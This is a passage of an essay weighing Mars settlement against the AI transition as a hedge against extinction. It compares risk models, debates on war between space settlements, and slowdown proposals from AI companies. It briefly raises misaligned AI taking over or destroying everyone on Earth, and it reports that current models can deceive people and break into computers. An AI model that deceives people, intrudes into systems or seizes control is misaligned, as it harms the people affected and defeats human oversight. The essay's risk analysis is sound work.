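That answer is decisive only for people who think the risk is high. If the risk were 2% a century, humanity would have about a two-in-three chance of lasting two millennia, and spreading to other stars could be a realistic way to make it safe. However, a risk that low would hardly make the present a time of perils.

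Settlements within the Solar System could exist much sooner, and they would give real protection against pandemics and some wars. But if they halved the 8.6% risk per century from causes other than AI, the remaining 4.3% would still be over 40 times the 0.1% in Thorstad's example.

Long survival would also give people reason to believe that the risk had probably been lower than they thought all along, even if the risk itself never changed. Someone might think the true risk is equally likely to be 20% or 1% a century, which makes their average estimate 10.5%. If humanity then survived ten centuries, they should put only about an 11% chance on the higher figure, and their average estimate would fall to 3%.

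A 20% chance of reaching a very low risk without AI, through wisdom, wealth, settlement and luck combined, seems generous. Multiplied by a 20% chance that AI doesn't arrive this century, that gives about a 4% chance of leaving the perilous period without an AI transition. So the end of the period depends almost entirely on that transition.

### If AI goes well but power stays divided

AI could also arrive without any misaligned system taking over, leaving several states and companies with powerful systems that obey them. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI could upset the balance of power and raise the odds of a great-power war. Small groups would also be more dangerous. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons and failed, partly for lack of skill. A similar group with an expert AI assistant might succeed.

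AI would also speed up the invention of new weapons, each of which brings its own transition. If ten such inventions each had a 2% chance of causing extinction, the total risk would be about 18%, whether they arrived over ten centuries or ten years. But over ten years, people would have less time to prepare between inventions, so the risk from each would probably be higher. Nobody knows how many dangerous technologies there are to discover, but if the number is limited, a civilisation that had learned to live with all of them would be safe, and AI could get it there much sooner.

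Settlements might do most to lower the later risk in this case, because AI-run industry could make them cheap. Suppose that each world has a 1% risk of destruction per century, with 0.9 percentage points from local disasters that strike worlds independently and 0.1 points from dangers that would destroy every world at once. Adding a second self-sufficient world to Earth would cut the post-peril risk from 1% to about 0.11% per century, provided that survivors resettle a lost world before they lose the other. In Thorstad's model, with a one-century perilous period, this raises the value of the 10% cut from 2 centuries to more than 18. Eight more worlds would raise it only to about 20 centuries, because they wouldn't reduce the shared 0.1% risk.

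The net benefit then depends on how much expansion adds to the risk of a catastrophe that destroys both worlds. If rivalry between them raised that risk by about 0.9 percentage points, it would cancel the whole benefit.

Deudney thinks expanding into space would make humanity less safe. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he argues that settled worlds would become rivals with no common government, and that the ability to move asteroids would give them weapons far more destructive than any on Earth. Mining companies would have peaceful reasons to develop the same ability, so it would be hard to ban.

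The philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, takes the argument further into the future. *The real issues with colonizing space* (2019) summarises an essay by Torres in the magazine *Nautilus*, which argues that settlers would gradually diverge into different species, come to distrust one another and eventually try to destroy one another. In a 2018 academic paper, Torres draws on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that people without a common power over them live in a state of war. On this view, space settlements would live in constant fear even when they weren't fighting.

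In a 2019 reply to Torres, Ćirković argues that aggression is a product of natural selection and that descendants who design their own minds could leave it behind. He argues that anyone attacking another star system would face long delays and enormous supply problems, and that the defenders could destroy whatever the attackers had come for. Billions of undefended stars would also offer the same resources. He dismisses some of the weapons Torres imagines. Scattering the stars of the Galaxy, for example, would take more energy than 3,000 suns would release if converted entirely into energy. He adds that minds and cultures would diverge on Earth too, and that much of the worst violence in history came from attempts to suppress diversity.

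His points about supply and distance are convincing for wars between stars, at least between opponents with similar technology. His claim about aggression is weaker, partly because he argues elsewhere in the paper that an AI devoted to building spaceships would outcompete one devoted to making paperclips and would fill the universe with its values. Such selection for expansion could favour aggressive settlements whether or not their inhabitants had inherited human instincts.

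Ćirković calls signal delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System "rather trivial". He uses this to reject the idea that a Mars colony would be more likely to drift into deadly conflict than people on Earth. Short delays make a common government easier, but they also mean neighbouring planets lack the protection he expects between stars. Nearby settlements could be close enough to attack one another and politically independent enough to want to. Deudney's warning applies best to these settlements, which are also the ones people could build first.

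If power stays divided, settlements could reduce or raise the later risk, depending mostly on whether their governments can agree on weapons limits and how to check compliance. If both sides trusted it, an AI might help by inspecting a country's weapons factory and reporting only whether it complied, without revealing how anything there worked.

### If one authority controls the risks

Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order that is internally coordinated and has no opponents. A singleton could ban dangerous experiments everywhere and would have no rival to race against. An aligned superintelligence might act as one, or a world government might use AI to enforce its rules. Torres has also found this prospect attractive, suggesting in IEET's *Top Three Strategies for Avoiding an Existential Risk* that a friendly superintelligence could help guide humanity through the present bottleneck.

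It's less clear that the authority would need superintelligence. Bostrom describes a "wise singleton sustainability threshold", the level of ability at which a patient, unopposed singleton that understood existential risk could eventually spread through much of the reachable universe. He thinks the threshold is low. According to *Superintelligence 8*, another post from the reading group on his book, humanity's present intelligence would be enough. If so, unity and patience would end the perilous period, and AI would matter mainly as a way to achieve them. But Bostrom defines his singleton as wise and unopposed, and Thorstad questions how a divided and impatient humanity could become either. AI is the only proposed way to get there that doesn't require most people to change first.

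Creating such an authority might be the most dangerous part. In the regime that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a state that tried to gain sole control of AI would provoke sabotage from its rivals, and sabotage could lead to war, which would be another transition risk. The authority might also be a tyranny that nobody could remove. Ćirković even suggests that every realistic singleton might be morally repugnant.

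An independent settlement could offer a refuge from a bad authority, but someone could also develop a weapon there unseen. To keep the risk at 0.1% a century, the authority would probably have to inspect every settlement and be able to shut down its laboratories. A settlement under that much control would still offer refuge from natural disasters and accidents, but not from the authority.

If the authority removed nearly all human-made risk, natural disasters would become the main danger. At Ord's estimate of a 0.01% risk per century, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 more centuries. Self-sufficient settlements on several worlds could reduce that risk much further, and a tenfold reduction would raise the expectation to about 100,000 centuries. A capable AI could achieve some of this reduction without settlements by deflecting asteroids. Settlement would still be very valuable over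 such a long future, but delaying its start by a century would add only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction.

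## Is it worth hurrying settlement, or slowing AI, to change the order?

Dangerous AI will probably arrive before a self-sufficient settlement, but people could try to reverse the order by speeding up settlement or slowing down AI. Speeding up settlement would reduce the risk from AI very little. Slowing down AI could reduce it much more, almost entirely because researchers would have more time to make AI safe.

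### What ten years of hurry would buy

Suppose extra spending could bring forward every possible date for a self-sufficient settlement by ten years. This would protect humanity from AI only if the settlement came first when it otherwise would not have, AI then killed everyone on Earth, and the settlement survived. The reduction in risk is therefore

$$\Delta P(S<A)\times p\times(1-q)$$

Here $\Delta P(S<A)$ is the added chance that settlement comes first, $p$ is the chance that AI destroys everyone on Earth, and $1-q$ is the chance that the settlement survives if that happens. If $\Delta P(S<A)$ is 2 percentage points and $p$ and $1-q$ are each 10%, hurrying settlement reduces the risk by 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000.

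Under the middle AI forecast used earlier, a ten-year head start would make a self-sufficient settlement about 1.9 percentage points more likely to come before transformative AI, not counting futures where AI arrives after 2100 or never. The head start would raise the chance of such a settlement from 5% to about 12% by 2050, and from 40% to about 47% by 2100. The same calculation gives about 4 points under the slow AI forecast and about 1 point under the fast one.

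| Assumption changed | Risk removed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| Hurrying adds 1 point to the chance of coming first | 0.01 |
| Hurrying adds 4 points | 0.04 |
| The settlement survives 2% of AI catastrophes | 0.004 |
| The settlement survives 40% of them | 0.08 |
| The chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% | 0.002 |
| The chance of an AI catastrophe is 50% | 0.1 |

Doubling any of the three factors doubles the result, so the chance of an AI catastrophe matters most because it is the least certain, varying fiftyfold in the table. But a higher chance of catastrophe also makes AI safety work more valuable, so it doesn't favour settlement over safety. The choice between those two depends most on the settlement's chance of survival. That chance depends largely on the AI's aims and reach, which a faster rocket programme can't change.

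In Thorstad's model, reducing risk by 0.02 percentage points is worth about 20 years of civilisation if the perilous period ends with this century and the later risk is 0.1% per century. The same reduction is worth about five weeks if the risk stays at 20% per century forever.

### Leaving the work to later generations

Gottlieb (2022), in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation*, explains why democracies are unlikely to hurry settlement. He thinks a settlement needs about a million people to be a robust hedge, and he cites a study by Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt suggesting that it would take at least a century to be able to grow enough food for that many on Mars. So neither the people who paid for the settlement nor their children would benefit from it.

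Most people give less weight to benefits that come later or go to strangers, which economists call discounting. At a discount rate of 5% a year, well-being a century from now counts for 0.76% as much as the same well-being today. In one American survey, people would give up 45 lives in 100 years to save one now. When another survey asked people to supply the number themselves, the ratio was only about three to one. Both surveys found some discounting, but the amount depends heavily on how the question is worded.

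The other obstacle is that every generation would prefer the next to pay, so the work may never begin. Gottlieb doubts that commerce would solve this, because mining the Moon or the asteroids doesn't need a large colony. He also rejects the Apollo programme as a hopeful precedent. America paid for it mainly to beat the Soviet Union, and by 1972 more than 60% of respondents to one survey thought the country was spending too much on space.

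His argument is about democratic governments, so it applies less well to SpaceX. A company can ignore voters, but it has to satisfy investors, who also discount the future.

Gottlieb is nevertheless wary of haste. If people learned that an asteroid would hit Earth in three years, they would stop discounting the future and rush to build a colony, but they would probably make mistakes they couldn't correct. A dictatorship determined to rule forever might also build a colony efficiently but make its inhabitants miserable. He recommends reforms such as citizens' assemblies that represent future generations, so that democracies start early enough to build carefully. Racing to settle Mars before transformative AI arrives would probably lead to mistakes similar to those in the asteroid case.

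Gottlieb argues against passing the buck to later generations, but he doesn't consider what would change if they had AI to help them. His case seems much weaker if they did, because leaving the work to them would be more like waiting for a better tool than shirking a duty. If safe AI landed a self-replicating seed factory on Mars in 2045, and the factory doubled in mass every year, it could reach a million tonnes by about 2058, decades before a slow programme started today without AI would.

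Delaying a settlement by a few decades adds almost no risk from asteroids, but a settlement that had to wait for transformative AI would come too late to hedge against the AI transition.

People interested in space governance (the rules for using and settling space) have debated a broader version of this problem. Critics say AI will overtake any work meant to pay off in 80 to 200 years. If a self-sustaining settlement needed 80 years of ordinary effort and AGI arrived in 60, misaligned AI could destroy everything people had built, while aligned AI could match those 60 years of progress in perhaps five. Defenders reply that this objection would count against every cause except AI.

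That reply goes too far, because a medicine that gives someone 50 more years of life has helped them even if AI later invents a better one, whereas a settlement still 20 years from independence has protected nobody. The objection therefore applies mainly to projects whose whole benefit comes late. One defender also concedes that speeding up space technology has little value, since space is likely to matter a great deal this century only if transformative AI arrives.

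The critics are less convincing about rules. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 still bars countries from claiming the Moon, although diplomats wrote it before anyone had landed there. AI could soon improve on an old rocket design, but it couldn't so easily replace an agreement governments had already accepted, or a public belief about how settlers should treat one another. Limits on weapons in space could also prevent a war before AI arrives. So work on agreements and values might survive the AI transition, though most early engineering work probably wouldn't.

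### How long AI would have to wait

If AI would otherwise become dangerous in 2035, delaying it until a settlement was ready would take 25 years if the settlement was ready by 2060, the earliest defensible date, and 65 years if it was ready in 2100, the middle of the settlement range. No leading AI company has proposed a fixed delay anywhere near that long.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. He links to "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from AI employees. Amodei would start with independent evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to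 work on safety.

He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Current models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can learn much more from them.

The companies have gone further since then. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. No security incident prompted the decision, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). After training each model that advances the frontier,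 Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to improve later models.

The delay is at least six weeks, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, and Amodei wants a law requiring a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects in the meantime and may extend the delay if its security hasn't improved enough by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

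*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these measures would gain.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic puts off pre-training by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks to top-expert-dominating AI |
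| 60-to-90-day waiting period for every improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1 to 2 years |
| Needed for a settlement in 2060 if AI is due in 2035 | 25 years |

The first three rows are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. The pre-training delay gains so little time because the company's other research continues. Even five months is only a sixtieth of the 25 years a settlement would need. Under the middle forecast, delaying AI by two years would raise the chance that settlement comes first by about half a percentage point.

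Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. He argues that making the risk very small would take "many years" and an agreement with China, because the US doesn't have enough of a lead to slow down alone for that long. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If transformative AI were due in 2035, even a 15-year delay would only push it to 2050, a decade before the earliest settlement.

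OpenAI's latest proposal could last longer because it has no fixed end. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's essay, the company called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said these limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable.

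Such a limit could give settlers the 16 or more years they would need between useful and dangerous AI. But OpenAI proposed the limit for a different purpose, and nobody yet knows how to set it. The company suggests starting with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but a perplexity score wouldn't directly show whether the model could run a mine or take over a government.

### What a delay would cost

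Delaying AI also means living longer with other dangers that a safe AI might have removed. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, weighs this added danger against the benefit of more time for safety research. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. He hopes only that these guesses have the right order of magnitude.

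On the other side, McAleese counts the state risks that build up each year from nature, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics. Using Ord's estimates, he puts them at about 0.003 percentage points a year. If these were the only dangers besides AI, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. He says AI could then be delayed by 1,000 years without a significant build-up of state risk, but by his own figure that delay would add about 3 percentage points, which is significant.

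New technologies other than AI are a much larger danger. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made threats come to about 8% over the century, or roughly 0.08 percentage points a year if spread evenly. If AI comes after these technologies, people have to survive them without the help it might give if it goes well, and then face the risk from AI too. McAleese therefore advises against delaying AI for hundreds of years, though he thinks a short delay would probably reduce the total risk.

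How long a delay should last depends on how quickly research makes AI safer. If research lowers AI's risk by one percentage point a year, it removes more than ten times the risk that other dangers add during the delay. But if AI's risk starts at Ord's 10% and each year of research removes a fiftieth of what is left, the first year removes 0.2 points. After about 40 years, the yearly reduction falls to about 0.09 points, which is no more than the other dangers add each year. On these assumptions, a delay of several decades could be worthwhile even if nobody ever settled Mars.

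This calculation treats every year of delay as equally useful, but that might not be true. McAleese warns that computer hardware would keep getting cheaper, so by the time the delay ended, more groups could afford to build a superintelligence, including some with no safety team. He suggests also slowing hardware progress, and speeding up protective technology while holding back dangerous technology. A war during the delay could also make the cooperation needed to maintain it much harder.

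The chance of settling space first adds little to the case for delaying AI. A 20-year delay would make settlement six to eight percentage points more likely to come first, but this would reduce risk by less than 0.1 points if the other two factors are 10% each. At the slower rate of safety progress above, safety research during those 20 years would reduce risk by about 3.3 points, while exposure to other dangers would add about 1.8.

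A faster Mars programme could also increase the total risk if SpaceX's orbital data centres sped up AI. On McAleese's figures, bringing dangerous AI forward by about a week would cancel the 0.02 points gained by achieving settlement ten years earlier. At the slower rate of progress, it would take about two months.

### Reasons to invest anyway

Transformative AI might arrive much later than most forecasters expect, and people who had abandoned settlement would then regret it. That is a good reason to keep some work going, but a weaker reason to hurry now, because evidence about AI will probably come in faster than a settlement can grow. If AI progress has clearly stalled by the early 2030s, governments and companies could expand their Mars programmes then, having missed only two or three launch windows.

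A settlement would also protect against other disasters, and hurrying it may reduce those risks more than the risk from AI. Ord's estimates for causes other than misaligned AI add up to about 0.86 percentage points of risk per decade. If a settlement would survive half of those catastrophes, having it ten years earlier would remove 0.43 points, or 0.17 points after allowing for a 40% chance that it ever becomes self-sufficient. But this assumes the risks stay as high after the AI transition. If safe AI removed them, the extra decade would matter only if AI arrived very late, and the benefit would be nearer 0.03 points.

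Shelters on Earth could provide some of the same protection sooner and more cheaply. Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra, whom Gottlieb quotes, think space refuges are "unlikely to be advantageous" if the only goal is to minimise the risk of global catastrophe, mainly because they cost so much. Launching the small 10,000-tonne outpost described earlier, with ten tankers for each ship, would cost about $20 billion at SpaceX's target price and $300 billion at the first Falcon 9's price. An underground shelter for the same few hundred people would avoid these launch costs, and its occupants could leave once a pandemic had ended.

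Gottlieb replies that shelters on Earth wouldn't protect against a massive asteroid, and he doubts they would do better than refuges in space against any threat. Their one clear advantage is that people could have them ready within a few years, while a Mars settlement that might be safer in 2100 can't help with a pandemic in 2035. Neither offers much protection against a hostile superintelligence, since a shelter would be even easier to reach than Mars.

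AI safety work compares even more favorably with hurrying settlement. To match the 0.02 points, it would need to cut Ord's 10% risk by only one part in 500, and it would protect people on Earth as well as their descendants. McAleese's guess of one point a year for the whole field is 50 times as large, so even if he were ten times too optimistic, a year of research would do more than a ten-year head start for settlers. It would probably cost less too. Ord estimated around 2020 that the world spent at most $50 million a year on reducing existential risk from AI. Even a hundred times that would be $5 billion a year, compared with about $90 billion a year to launch a Mars city at SpaceX's target price. But if the most promising projects already had enough staff, one more researcher would achieve much less than the field's average.

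Technology developed for settlement could be useful long before any settlement was independent of Earth. Systems that grow food without sunlight could help people survive a nuclear winter, and compact factories for medicines could supply a country cut off by war. Gottlieb thinks a small Mars colony might earn money by licensing its inventions on Earth, though he sees no reason to expect the owners to spend the profits on a larger colony. But engineers could develop much of this technology without going to Mars.

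If people spend more on settlement now, the best place to start is probably research that future AI couldn't speed up much. Breeding mice in Martian gravity and testing life support for long periods would cost far less than building a city, and the results would be useful whether people settled Mars before or after the AI transition.
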